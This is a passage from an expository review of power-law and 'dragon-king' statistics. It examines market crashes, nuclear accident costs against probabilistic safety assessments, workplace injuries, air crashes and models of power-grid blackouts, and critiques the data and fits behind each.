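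This classification cannot show that a price pattern precedes endogenous crashes, because endogenous crashes are defined by that pattern. The 25 cases are also not independent, since the crash of October 1987 appears in the lists for several indices. Johansen and Sornette class that crash as endogenous in New York, London and Hong Kong but as exogenous in Frankfurt and Tokyo, where they attribute it to the American collapse. A regulator watching all the markets together would count it as a single endogenous event.

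The outside causes are also uncertain, because Johansen and Sornette looked for them after the fact. They tentatively linked Frankfurt's crash of 16 October 1989 to the forced resignation of the East German leader Erich Honecker, but Wall Street had fallen almost 7 per cent on the previous trading day. They classed a 1974 fall in Hong Kong as exogenous even though they found no event to explain it. The price pattern did not always precede an outlier. Four bubbles that they identified from it in Hong Kong ended in gradual declines or corrections.

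### Different mechanisms, similar prices

Sornette still held in 2025 that large drawdowns form a separate class, and named herding and borrowing among the causes. *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025) lists three common explanations for the cubic law of returns. Prices may grow by random proportional steps, very large investors may place very large orders, or traders may imitate one another. Only imitation involves a cascade from trader to trader. Slow changes in volatility can also produce a heavy tail, even if returns follow a bell curve at any given level of volatility, because the record mixes calm periods with turbulent ones.

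In markets too, the tail exponent is not enough to identify the mechanism. A long run of losses narrows the possibilities only a little, because traders may be selling because others are selling, or many may be reacting separately to the same bad news over several days. Price records can rule out simple models, such as Mandelbrot's stable law or independent daily returns. They can also show that volatility persists and that some falls are deeper than they would be if daily returns were independent.

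Records of who traded, and why, can reveal causes of a crash that price data alone cannot. After the flash crash, American regulators traced the orders of individual firms and found that a large fund had begun an automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts while traders were nervous. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, then amplified the fall. Filimonov and Sornette class the event as endogenous because no outside news caused it, which is reasonable if the fund counts as part of the market. But the fund's order was also an unusually large shock to the other traders.

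## Records of nuclear accidents

Engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident in far more detail than anyone does for a market crash. Researchers can therefore compare the nuclear record with these estimates as well as with a fitted curve. The comparison is difficult because the record is short and two or three accidents account for most of the losses.

### The engineers' estimates

Engineers estimate the risk of an accident with probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). They list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and draw a tree of what could follow each one. The tree branches wherever a pump, valve or operator may succeed or fail, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that sequence. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators fail in one such case in 1,000, and in a tenth of those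 failures nobody restores power in time. That path damages the reactor core about once in 200,000 years of operation. Adding the frequencies of all the paths that damage the core gives the core damage frequency. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reports that the assessment for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland covers more than 200 starting events and fills over 10,000 pages.

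A second level of analysis estimates how often a damaged core would release a large amount of radioactivity, and a third estimates the harm and cost outside the plant. Regulators in most countries require the first two levels, but engineers seldom carry out the third.

For light-water reactors, the most common type, most estimates of core damage frequency lie between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or one accident in every 10,000 to 100,000 years of running a single reactor. Some new or refitted plants have estimates near 10⁻⁶. Estimated frequencies of large releases of radioactive material are typically ten times lower than those of core damage.

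The world's reactors have run for about 15,000 reactor-years, long enough to expect 1.5 core-damage accidents at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or 0.15 at 10⁻⁵. Three have occurred, at Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl in the Soviet Union (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011), and they damaged five reactors. If accidents happen independently, the chance of three or more is 19 per cent at 10⁻⁴ but only 0.05 per cent at 10⁻⁵. The upper end of the engineers' range is therefore credible as an average over all reactors since the 1950s, but the lower end is not. The estimates for large releases fit the record less well, since even at the higher figure of 10⁻⁵ the chance of two or more is about 1 per cent. However, Chernobyl's reactor was not a light-water reactor, and specialists disagree about whether to count it.

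Bizet and Lévêque (2016) calculate that a fleet of 400 reactors would have a major accident every 25 years on average at the rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year suggested by past events, but every 2,500 years at a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) figure of 10⁻⁶.

### Predicted and recorded losses

Sornette and colleagues thought three accidents were too few for a reliable comparison, so they added smaller ones. The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool had searched archives, newspapers and press reports for nuclear events that killed someone or cost more than $50,000, and had found 99 between 1952 and 2009. The losses followed a power law with μ of 0.7 ± 0.1. The PSA curve, from an American safety study of the 1970s, fell quickly above $1 billion, and losses above $1 billion were about a hundred times as frequent in the record as on the curve.

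That curve is old, which weakens the comparison, but later assessments leave a similar gap. Hofert and Wüthrich (2013), in *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents*, cite a 1998 assessment of the Swiss plant at Mühleberg, which put the chance of a loss above $1 billion at one in a million per year. In the larger database that Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette later compiled, five events since 1980 cost more than $1.1 billion each, in about 13,900 reactor-years. That is one event per 2,800 reactor-years, 360 times the Mühleberg figure. Mühleberg may be safer than the average plant, and part of the gap may arise because the database counts lost electricity production as a cost.

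Sornette and colleagues then fitted their cascade model to both curves, estimating the chance β that an accident continues to another stage and the factor Λ by which the damage grows at each stage.

| Fitted to | β | Λ | Tail exponent μ | Change in expected damage per stage (βΛ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA curve | 0.90 | 1.05 | 2.2 | 0.945 |
| Accident record | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.54 | 1.045 |

The exponent μ depends on β and Λ. Raising β alone from 0.90 to 0.95 would lower μ from 2.2 to 1.05, raising Λ alone from 1.05 to 1.10 would lower it to 1.1, and making both changes would lower it to 0.54. The mean and variance of losses are both finite at 2.2 and both infinite at 0.54. An assessment that is wrong by only about 5 per cent at each stage could therefore misjudge the frequency of great disasters by orders of magnitude.

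The calculation shows how sensitive such estimates can be, but it does not identify the error in PSA. With the values fitted to the record, an accident that starts with $10 million of damage needs about 24 stages to reach $1 billion, whereas Sornette and colleagues list only five levels of protection at a nuclear plant. The fit is also imprecise. The ends of the confidence intervals for β and Λ give exponents from about 0.3 to 0.8, and the central value of 0.54 is lower than the 0.7 the researchers obtained directly from the losses.

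### Fewer accidents, heavier tail

Sovacool, Wheatley and Sornette extended Sovacool's database and published their analysis in two versions, which readers often confuse. The preprint of April 2015 covered 174 events. The journal version, published in 2017, used different data and methods. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) summarised the journal version in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, counting 216 events, of which 104 cost at least $20 million.

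In the preprint, Wheatley and colleagues studied events above the same threshold of $20 million, in 2013 dollars, with each death valued at $6 million. The annual number of events per reactor fell from the 1970s, dropped further after Chernobyl, and then levelled off at 0.002 to 0.003, or about one event a year worldwide with 388 reactors running.

Around 1980, soon after Three Mile Island, the median loss fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail of the loss distribution grew heavier. The tail decayed exponentially before 1980 and followed a power law with μ of about 0.55 afterwards. At that exponent, about one in nine events costing at least $20 million would exceed $1 billion. In the journal version, Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined.

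Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the reforms after Three Mile Island reduced moderate accidents but not extreme ones, and may even have made extreme ones more common. This would fit the theory that controlling small failures can let a system build up to a large one, though no one has observed such a build-up in a reactor.

Sornette and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in 2012. They split their 99 events into three periods, separated by the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl accidents, and found no significant difference between the tails of the three periods. Smaller groups of 25 events also had exponents near 0.7. They inferred that the industry had become better at preventing accidents but no better at limiting them once they had begun.

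Neither result is secure. An exponent estimated from 25 events has a standard error of about 0.14, so the earlier comparison could easily have missed a change. The later comparison gave a p-value of 0.015 in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but the researchers chose 1980 as the dividing year after noticing a change in the data, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. They also acknowledge that operators probably reported more small events after Three Mile Island, which would by itself lower the median.

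The kinds of site in the record also changed. Seven of the 15 costliest events in the preprint occurred at Rocky Flats in the United States, Sellafield in Britain and Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. All three sites had made material or parts for nuclear weapons, and all seven events date from before 1980. Some of the difference between the two periods may therefore come from comparing weapons plants with power stations.

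In an appendix to the preprint, Wheatley and colleagues fitted several curves to all the losses above $20 million from both periods. A lognormal did about as well as a pair of power laws joined at $800 million, and both did better than a single power law. In the paired fit, μ was 0.27 below $800 million and 0.87 above it, so the frequency of losses fell faster with size among the largest losses than among the moderate ones. From the post-1980 data, the same researchers proposed the opposite, an extra-heavy tail at the top.

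### Four very large releases

The claim that reactor disasters are dragon-kings rests mainly on radiation. The Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale is logarithmic, like earthquake magnitude, and defines an accident's score as

M = log₁₀(20R)

where R is the radioactivity released in terabecquerels, a unit of radioactive decay. One extra point means a release ten times larger. In the preprint, 15 events scored above 3.5. Four of them formed a tight cluster at the top: Chernobyl (8.0), Three Mile Island (7.9), Fukushima (7.5) and Kyshtym (7.3), where an explosion occurred in 1957. Next came Rocky Flats at 5.2, with a release more than a hundred times smaller than Kyshtym's.

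Wheatley and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the scores, which corresponds to a power law for the releases with μ of about 0.3. The fit took into account that four events lay above the rest, but not how far above. The curve implies that about one of the 15 releases would be at least as large as Kyshtym's, whereas four were. The curve is only roughly determined, however, and would imply three if the exponent were one standard error lower.

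They then compared a single exponential with a mixture model that has a separate hump at 7.7. The mixture model assigned each of the four events to the hump with a probability of at least 0.94 and fitted better than the exponential (p = 0.04). Wheatley and Sornette reported p = 0.01 for the same comparison, with identical fitted parameters.

Other tests of the 15 scores gave conflicting results. An outward test identified all four outliers, an inward test found none, and the DK-test gave a p-value of 0.13. When Wheatley and Sornette used 20 events instead of 15, the mixture test gave a p-value of 0.06 and all the other tests gave 0.33 or more. They prefer the mixture test, which did best on tightly clustered outliers in their simulations. But in simulated samples of 15 with no outliers, it falsely detected outliers 16 per cent of the time instead of the intended 10.

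Two events in the cluster are also open to question. The Kyshtym accident did not happen at a power station. Three Mile Island ranks second on the magnitude scale, but Sornette and colleagues left it out of their 2012 count of large releases because little radioactive gas or iodine escaped. Without these two events, the cluster consists of Chernobyl and Fukushima.

Wheatley and colleagues interpret the gap in the scores as a threshold near 5, above which accidents run out of control. A simpler explanation is that a core or waste tank holds a vast amount of radioactivity and releases a sizeable share of it when containment fails. The sizes of the largest releases would then depend on how much the site held.

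The evidence from financial losses is weaker. In the preprint, the DK-test on Fukushima, Chernobyl and a 1995 accident at Tsuruga in Japan gave p-values close to 0.1 across a range of thresholds. Three Mile Island and Kyshtym each cost less than $3 billion in the same data, so a very large release did not always lead to a very large loss.

### Waiting for another Fukushima

The return period of a Fukushima-sized loss depends on how often events happen and what share of them grow that large. The preprint puts Fukushima's cost at $166 billion. With 0.003 events per reactor-year and 388 reactors, there are 1.16 events a year above $20 million. In the plain model, with a single power law and μ = 0.55, the share that reaches Fukushima's cost is

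(20 / 166,089)^0.55 ≈ 0.7 per cent

with both losses in millions of dollars. Multiplying this by 1.16 gives a yearly chance of 0.8 per cent, or a return period of about 120 years.

The two-layer model uses a heavier tail, with μ = 0.4, for losses above $1.1 billion. Five of the 59 events since 1980, or 8.5 per cent, exceeded that amount. Under the model, an event above $1.1 billion has a (1,100 / 166,089)^0.4, or 13.4 per cent, chance of reaching Fukushima's cost. This gives a 1.3 per cent yearly chance of an event at least that costly, or a return period of about 75 years.

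| Model in the preprint | Events per reactor-year | Yearly chance of a Fukushima-sized loss | Return period | Time until the chance reaches 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.002 | 0.54% | 185 years | 130 years |
| Plain | 0.003 | 0.82% | 120 years | 85 years |
| Two-layer | 0.002 | 0.88% | 115 years | 80 years |
| Two-layer | 0.003 | 1.3% | 75 years | 50 years |

The last two columns differ because a return period is the average time between events. The chance of at least one event reaches 50 per cent before one return period has passed, and 63 per cent by the end of it. The preprint's widely quoted "50% chance" of another Fukushima within 50 years comes from the bottom row, its most pessimistic case. In the journal version, the chance reaches 50 per cent after 60 to 150 years, which corresponds to a return period of roughly 85 to 215 years.

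The preprint also has an error in equation 10, which gives the probability of at least one sufficiently large event in τ years as exp(−λvτP), where λ is the event rate per reactor, v is the number of reactors and P is the share of events that are large enough. That expression is the probability of no such event, and the correct one is 1 − exp(−λvτP). The error does not affect the published waiting times, because both expressions equal one half at the same τ and the return period is 1/(λvP) in either case.

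The statistical uncertainty is much larger than the difference between the two versions. The exponent of 0.4 in the two-layer model comes from five events and has a standard error of 0.19. Moving it by one standard error changes the return period from 75 years to about 30 or about 200. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016), an article for general readers, puts the standard error of its estimates at about 50 per cent, which seems optimistic.

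Hofert and Wüthrich analysed an earlier edition of Sovacool's database and found a thinner tail. All 61 accidents above $20 million gave a μ of 0.56, close to the preprint's figure, but the 19 largest gave about 0.78, which they used for losses above $150 million. Their final model implies that a loss of $166 billion or more would occur about once in 540 years. They had entered Fukushima at an early estimate of $28 billion, and correcting that figure lowers the exponent to about 0.73 and the return period to about 400 years. The joined power laws in the preprint's appendix also imply about 400 years, if events continue at 1.16 a year.

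Both groups nevertheless find μ below 1. Hofert and Wüthrich conclude that insurers cannot offer unlimited cover for nuclear accidents at any finite premium. In the preprint's plain model, the average loss per event is $1.5 billion if losses are capped at the cost of Fukushima, and $5.4 billion if the cap is ten times higher.

### What the costs measure

Sornette and colleagues warned in 2012 that Sovacool's database was a "best effort" and not reliable enough to support policy recommendations. Hofert and Wüthrich found that every Asian accident in their edition of it came from Japan or India, and that more than half of the losses below $20 million were American. Reporting probably explains part of both patterns, because many of the events came from English-language newspapers.

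Members of the same research group later built a replacement. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, collected about 900 events, more than 90 per cent of them with official sources, and judged their database to be of much higher quality than Sovacool's. They also re-estimated the costs, now including items such as replacement power and safety refits at other plants.

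| Accident | Cost in the 2015 preprint (2013 dollars) | Cost in the 2018 database (2017 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Fukushima | $166 billion | $244–415 billion |
| Chernobyl | $32 billion | $213–356 billion |
| Three Mile Island | $2.8 billion | $110–225 billion |

In between, a University of Sussex statement on the journal version put the cost of Three Mile Island at about $10 billion. Most of the later increase comes from safety refits that regulators required worldwide. Without the refits, the range is about $10 billion to $25 billion, and Wheatley and colleagues concede that they could be left out because they made other reactors safer. Three Mile Island therefore cost far more than ordinary accidents only if the refits are counted.

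Such revisions hardly affect the exponent μ. Raising the estimated cost of Fukushima from $28 billion to $166 billion in Hofert and Wüthrich's full sample lowers μ only from 0.564 to about 0.555.

More basically, cost does not closely follow the physical severity of an accident. In 2007 an earthquake shut down the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in Japan. The plant's safety systems worked, and the event was rated 0 on the International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from 0 to 7. It still cost an estimated $12.6 billion to $16.1 billion, mostly in lost output. A 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama caused no meltdown but led to costs of $32 billion to $54 billion, mainly because other plants had to refit. A heavy tail in such figures reflects the decisions of regulators and governments as well as equipment failures, so it is poor evidence for a cascade of failing barriers inside a plant.

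### The defence of PSA

PSA specialists reply that comparing their figures with accident records misuses them. Many assessments cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant. They usually assume a good safety culture and model one reactor at a time, whereas the tsunami at Fukushima struck several at once. The specialists consider the method sound and its results useful for comparing designs and finding weak points.

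The reply is reasonable, but it is also an admission that the published figures understate the total risk. Sornette and colleagues note that politicians and insurers sometimes use these figures as if they covered all of it. Analysts also cannot prove that their list of accident sequences is complete. In the precursor analysis, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues report that the American regulator's models missed 30 per cent of the significant near-accidents in the United States between 2000 and 2010.

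Another objection is that the industry learns from accidents. Engineers made multiple barriers a general principle after a fire at Windscale in 1957, and operators introduced full control-room simulators after Three Mile Island, so a 50-year average describes reactors that have since changed. In the preprint, Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers successfully price many risks that change over time. That works well for car accidents, which provide thousands of new cases a year, but reactors have only about one event above $20 million a year.

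### Counting near-accidents

Accident precursors help analysts estimate how often reactor cores are damaged, despite the small number of disasters. A precursor is an event that did not damage a reactor core but would have done so if more had gone wrong. For example, the tsunami that wrecked Fukushima Daiichi also flooded the neighbouring Daini plant, where one surviving power line helped the operators to keep control. Analysts use PSA models to estimate the chance that each precursor could have led to core damage, then add up these chances and divide by the number of reactor-years of operation. Ten precursors with a chance of one in 1,000 each, over 100 reactor-years, would give a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

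Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues used this method to find that the core damage frequency of American reactors fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. The recent level is below 10⁻⁴ and perhaps as low as 10⁻⁵, in line with the engineers' figures. The historical average for all commercial reactors, based on five damaged cores, is 3.3 × 10⁻⁴. The estimate for Eastern Europe was about 5 × 10⁻⁴ even without Chernobyl, but it is based on rougher data and may not reflect recent improvements.

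These results support the claim that the industry learned, and three of the researchers, Wheatley, Kröger and Sornette, had earlier published criticisms of PSA. But the test is only partly independent, because PSA models supply the probabilities for each precursor. It also measures how often cores melt, and provides little information about how much a meltdown costs. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues multiply a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year by an average cost of $100 billion to get $10 million per reactor-year, or about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times less than the comparable figure for fossil fuels. That calculation needs a finite average cost, but the power laws fitted to the accident record have an infinite average unless costs are capped.

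The group has since enlarged its collection. *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* contains 1,250 events, classified by characteristics including origin, failure chain and contributing factors. Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2022), in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, developed simplified models for analysing precursors without a full assessment of each plant.

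Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, applied generic models of this kind to a large set of precursors. They again found a power law with a separate dragon-king regime for the largest events. Their main result is that external causes account for 95 per cent of the risk. They calculate that new designs that focus on these causes could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years across the world's reactors. The return periods estimated for the existing fleet are shorter.

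The 95 per cent figure is a share of risk, not of incidents. In the 2018 database, only 13 per cent of the power-plant events that could have affected the core began outside the nuclear and turbine systems, and these include fires in auxiliary buildings as well as natural hazards. The definitions may differ, but the contrast suggests that outside causes are fairly rare and unusually dangerous, perhaps because a flood or an earthquake can disable several safety systems at once.

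This complicates Sornette's account of dragon-kings, in which extreme events arise from a system's own dynamics and so give warning. A plant's internal weaknesses can still amplify an outside shock, and an inspector can find those weaknesses in advance. But if outside causes dominate to this extent, monitoring a reactor for signs of approaching instability would miss most of the danger, and better estimates of the floods and earthquakes each site may face would reveal more of it.

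## Records of industrial accidents and blackouts

Reactor accidents are so rare that the answers to most questions about them depend on two or three events. Factories, airlines and power grids fail far more often, so researchers can fit curves to hundreds of events, and sometimes hundreds of thousands, though more data has not always led to better tests.

### Injuries by days lost

The largest record comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which put the number of injuries and illnesses that kept American private-sector workers off work in 2015 at 902,160. The Bureau groups the cases by days lost, in seven ranges from one day to "31 or more". In *Workplace Accidents and Self-Organized Criticality*, Mauro, Diehl and colleagues (2018) plotted the average number of cases per day of absence at the midpoint of each range and fitted a straight line to the points on log-log axes. They repeated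 this for 28 industries and industry groupings. R² was above 0.9 in every case and 0.977 for all private industry, and they concluded that self-organised criticality governs workplace accidents.

For any falling curve, a high R² is weak evidence of a power law, and here the line was fitted to only six points. The researchers left out the seventh range because it has no midpoint, which excluded 258,330 cases, 29 per cent of the total, including all the most serious ones. The Bureau's counts also allow a check without a fitted line, because a power law has the same exponent between any two sizes.

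| Days lost, at least | Share of cases | μ between this row and the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.22 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.38 |
| 6 | 57% | 0.37 |
| 11 | 46% | 0.41 |
| 21 | 35% | 0.52 |
| 31 | 29% | |

The exponent more than doubles over the range, so the curve bends downwards. The researchers' line has a density exponent of about 1, which means a μ of about 0. Such a curve puts as many cases between 100 and 1,000 days as between 10 and 100, so it needs an upper limit. That limit would have to be roughly 170 days to give the 258,330 omitted cases.

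Mauro and colleagues see the fit as support for the "accident triangle" of Herbert Heinrich, an early writer on industrial safety. Heinrich held that minor and serious accidents have the same causes, so preventing the minor ones also prevents the serious ones. Preventing minor accidents may be good advice, but a distribution of accident sizes can't show that accidents share a cause, and this one includes no deaths. Severity also differs by industry, with 48 per cent of cases in mining leading to 31 or more lost days, against 29 per cent overall. This fits an objection, which Mauro and colleagues mention and reject, that the triangle holds only for pooled data and that high-risk work needs its own precautions.

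### Where capacity ends the tail

The number of people aboard limits how many an air crash can kill, apart from deaths on the ground. Tseng, Lee and Li (2009), in *Heavy-Tailed Distributions in Fatal Traffic Accidents*, found that deaths per crash from 1978 to 2007 roughly followed a power law between 5 and 200 deaths, with μ between 0.4 and 0.6. Above 200 deaths, the frequency of crashes fell much faster. If the power law had continued with a μ of 0.5, about one in 63 of the crashes that kill at least five people would kill at least 20,000.

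Their explanation involves no cascade. It assumes that every aircraft is equally likely to crash and that the number of deaths is equally likely to be anything from one to the aircraft's capacity. Using the actual capacities of aircraft in service, they got a power law with μ of about 0.2, or 0.3 once they allowed for small planes flying more often. Even 0.3 is below the observed exponent, and they judged the fit by eye. But the model also accounts for the drift towards heavier tails over the three decades, since airlines were buying larger planes. The gaps between crashes averaged about five days and looked random, as expected if no crash affected the next.

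Similarly, a tanker cannot spill more than its cargo, and a mine explosion cannot kill more people than are in or near the mine. Chemical releases and dam failures have much higher limits because they reach people outside the site. In the Paul Scherrer Institute's database of severe energy accidents, most hydropower deaths come from the 1975 failure of the Banqiao and Shimantan dams in China, which the Swiss institute estimates killed about 26,000 people. Wheatley and Sornette name chemical spills and dam ruptures among the industrial catastrophes that seem to follow power laws, but they test neither in their five case studies. A power law is plausible for these hazards, but the evidence is much weaker than for blackouts.

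### The blackout record

Research on large blackouts mostly concerns high-voltage transmission grids, which carry electricity over long distances, rather than the local distribution networks that deliver it to homes and businesses. North American utilities must report a disturbance if, for example, it cuts off more than 50,000 customers for an hour, or at least 300 megawatts of demand for more than 15 minutes. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) studied 15 years of these reports in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts*. They found that blackout sizes had a power-law tail and that the series had moderate long-term correlations. The same analysis of data from a sandpile model gave results of the same form.

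Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, extended the record to 22 years and applied the test of Clauset and colleagues, which a power law passes if the p-value is above 0.1. They treated the eastern and western grids separately because they run largely independently, and corrected the sizes of four of the largest western blackouts. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, used the same test on American reports from 2002 to 2018.

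| Record | Measure of size | Events above threshold | μ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 1984–2006 | Megawatts lost | 123 | 1.16 ± 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Western grid | Megawatts lost | 102 | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Eastern grid | Megawatts lost | 204 | 0.82 ± 0.06 | 0.04 |
| North America, 1984–2006 | Customers | 252 | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Western grid | Customers | 70 | 0.92 ± 0.11 | 0.99 |
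| Eastern grid | Customers | 153 | 0.84 ± 0.07 | 0.37 |
| United States, 2002–2018 | Customers | 448 | 1.31 ± 0.08 | 0.32 |

Six of the seven records pass the test. Carreras and colleagues attribute the eastern record's failure to a shortage of large blackouts. This is unconvincing, because short records usually pass more easily and the eastern record has twice as many events in its tail as the western one. The exponents for customers range from 0.82, which implies an infinite mean, to 1.31, which implies a finite one. Part of the difference comes from the threshold, which was 90,000 customers for the lower exponent and 140,000 for the higher. Clauset and colleagues used a still higher threshold and also got 1.3, but could not rule out a lognormal distribution.

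Whatever its exact shape, the tail is heavy enough to make averages very unreliable. The western grid had 111 blackouts of at least 100 megawatts in 22 years, or about five a year. Resampling them gave an average size of 1,500 megawatts. The average for a single year comes within 500 megawatts of that figure only 15 per cent of the time, and the average for a decade only slightly more than half the time. Blackouts above 1,000 megawatts also cost more in total than the far more common ones between 100 and 1,000. They cost nearly three times as much if cost is proportional to the power lost, and about 12 times as much if large blackouts also last longer, as they appear to in the record.

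Weron and Simonsen did not see self-organised criticality in these reports. Their paper *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* found the same power law, with μ of about 1, but also found that 30 per cent of blackouts happened in July and August and that long gaps between blackouts were more common than an exponential distribution allows. They argued that a self-organised critical system should give exponential gaps. Carreras and colleagues answered in 2016 that the rate of triggering events had drifted over the years, which is enough to produce the long gaps, and that the gaps reflect the timing of the triggers and not the condition of the grid. This is a good answer, because the slope of a sandpile can't be inferred from the times at which grains are dropped on it either.

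The main remaining evidence of self-tuning in the blackout record is its long-term correlations. These are measured with the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 for a series without memory and higher if unusually bad periods tend to persist. For megawatts lost, the longer record gave 0.60 for the eastern grid, which indicates slight memory, and 0.46 for the western grid, which indicates no detectable memory. The power law passes the test for the western grid but fails it for the eastern one.

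### A grid that returns to its critical load

Because the record is short, the case for self-organised criticality in power grids relies heavily on models. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) begins with a model of 1,000 identical components. Each carries a random load, spread evenly between a minimum and a limit of 1, and every failure adds 0.0004 to the load on each of the others. If the average load is 0.8, the loads lie between 0.6 and 1, so an extra 0.0004 pushes one component in 1,000 over its limit. Each failure then causes one more on average, so the branching number R is 1.

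| Average load | R | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | Large cascades are exponentially rare |
| 0.8 | 1 | Power law, with μ of about 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | All 1,000 components fail in 80% of cases |

Simulations that use the real laws of electric circuits, including one of a realistic 1,000-node European grid, also show a critical load at which the average blackout suddenly grows. To explain why a grid would run at that load, the group built a model of a grid that evolves over the years, called OPA after the institutions that developed it.

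1. Raise all demand by a small fixed percentage. (Real demand was growing by about 2 per cent a year at the time.)
2. Knock out lines at random.
3. Recalculate the flows and adjust the generators so as to cut off as few customers as possible. Any line that is overloaded in the process fails with a fixed probability.
4. Repeat step 3 until no more lines fail. The demand cut off is the size of the blackout.
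5. If there was a blackout, slightly raise the capacity of the lines involved. Add generators when spare capacity runs low.
6. Return to step 1.

Growing demand corresponds to the grains falling on a sandpile, and upgrades correspond to the grains lost at its edge. A lightly loaded grid has few blackouts and so gets few upgrades, which lets demand catch up with capacity. An overloaded grid has many blackouts, and the repairs and upgrades that follow restore some margin. In the simulations, the average load on a line settled at about 70 per cent of its capacity. When generators and lines expanded together, blackout sizes followed a power law close to that of North American blackouts.

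When the researchers stopped lines in the model from failing whenever fewer than ten were overloaded, small blackouts became rarer. But demand kept growing, the grid settled into a new balance, and large blackouts became more common. The researchers therefore recommend judging any safety measure by its effect on blackouts of all sizes over decades.

These results follow from a feedback that the researchers built into the model, so they show how a grid could tune itself, not that any grid does. The simulated exponents also match the American records poorly. Dobson and colleagues list simulated values of μ between 0.4 and 0.6, and a later model of the same type, in *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016), gave 0.54, while the American records above give 0.8 to 1.3. Older fits to records from Sweden, Norway and New Zealand are closer, at 0.6 or 0.7. Overloads alone do not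 produce a power law either. In the overload model of *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020), most blackouts were either small or nearly total, and an approximate power law appeared only in small networks with barely enough links to stay connected.

Highly optimised tolerance can also reproduce the American blackout data, but it fits best if engineers are assumed to put some of their resources in the wrong places.

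### Blackouts as large as cities

Nesti and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. City populations follow a power law, so demand is spread very unevenly across a grid, and a blackout that cuts off part of a big city's supply will be big.

In one model of blackouts, each node of the grid is a city, and each inhabitant uses one unit of power. Generation costs least when it is spread evenly over the nodes, so small cities export power and big ones import it. Planners set the lines' limits to suit these flows. Then a random line fails and the flows shift. The most overloaded line trips, then the next, until the grid is stable or has split into islands. If an island has more demand than generation, some of its customers lose power.

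Suppose one city has nearly all the demand and the grid has n nodes. Each of the other nodes sends it a share λ/n of what it uses, where λ is the loading factor, a number up to 1 that says how close to their emergency limits the lines run. If the cascade separates k nodes from the city, it loses

S = λ × (k/n) × (the city's demand)

In a grid of six nodes that loses two, with λ = 0.9, the city loses 30 per cent of its supply. The size of the blackout is a fixed fraction of the size of the city, so blackout sizes have the same tail exponent as city sizes. The argument extends to many cities because a very large sum of power-law quantities is usually due to one very large term, a property statisticians call the single big jump.

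The American data are consistent with this. Nesti and colleagues estimate μ at 1.37 for city populations and 1.31 for customers affected by blackouts, each with an error of about 0.08. When they replaced the unequal cities in their simulations with cities of evenly spread sizes, the heavy tail in blackout sizes disappeared.

If they are right, reinforcing the grid makes large blackouts rarer without changing the shape of the distribution of blackout sizes. By their formula, lowering λ from 0.9 to 0.7 cuts the frequency of very large blackouts by about 29 per cent, if the cascades still disconnect the same nodes. They suggest spending on local generation and storage instead, so that people can get through a blackout of a given length.

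The agreement between the exponents is weaker than it looks, because the blackout estimates for 1984 to 2006 are mostly below 1 and would not match the exponent for city sizes. The biggest blackouts also fit the explanation poorly. The August 2003 blackout hit about 50 million people in eight American states and two Canadian provinces, while New York City has about eight million, so no single city dominated the total. A real grid also has a fixed set of cities, not a new random set for each blackout. The researchers concede that such a grid needs about 10,000 nodes before the power law appears, and their simulation of the German grid, which has fewer than 600, did not produce one.

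### Evidence that could separate them

In the German simulation, nearly 98 per cent of blackouts at a loading factor of 0.7 involved a single disconnection, and even at 0.9 fewer than 4 per cent involved four or more. A large blackout in the city model consists of a few big losses, whereas in a branching process it builds up from many small ones. A minute-by-minute record of how many customers lost power at each stage could therefore distinguish the two models better than a comparison of exponents. Investigators reconstruct such sequences after major failures, as they did for the Iberian blackout of 2025, but a fair test would also need them for ordinary blackouts, chosen without regard to how they unfolded.

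Counting failed lines instead of customers would also help show whether the heavy tail comes from cities or from cascades near a critical point. Such cascades should produce a heavy tail most directly in the number of lines that trip, whereas cities give no particular reason to expect one there. R could also be estimated from how many lines fail at each stage. Carreras and colleagues point out that one year of a large utility's data is enough to measure R, because this average does not itself have a heavy tail. Evidence that R stays well below 1 would count heavily against the idea that the grid operates near a critical point.

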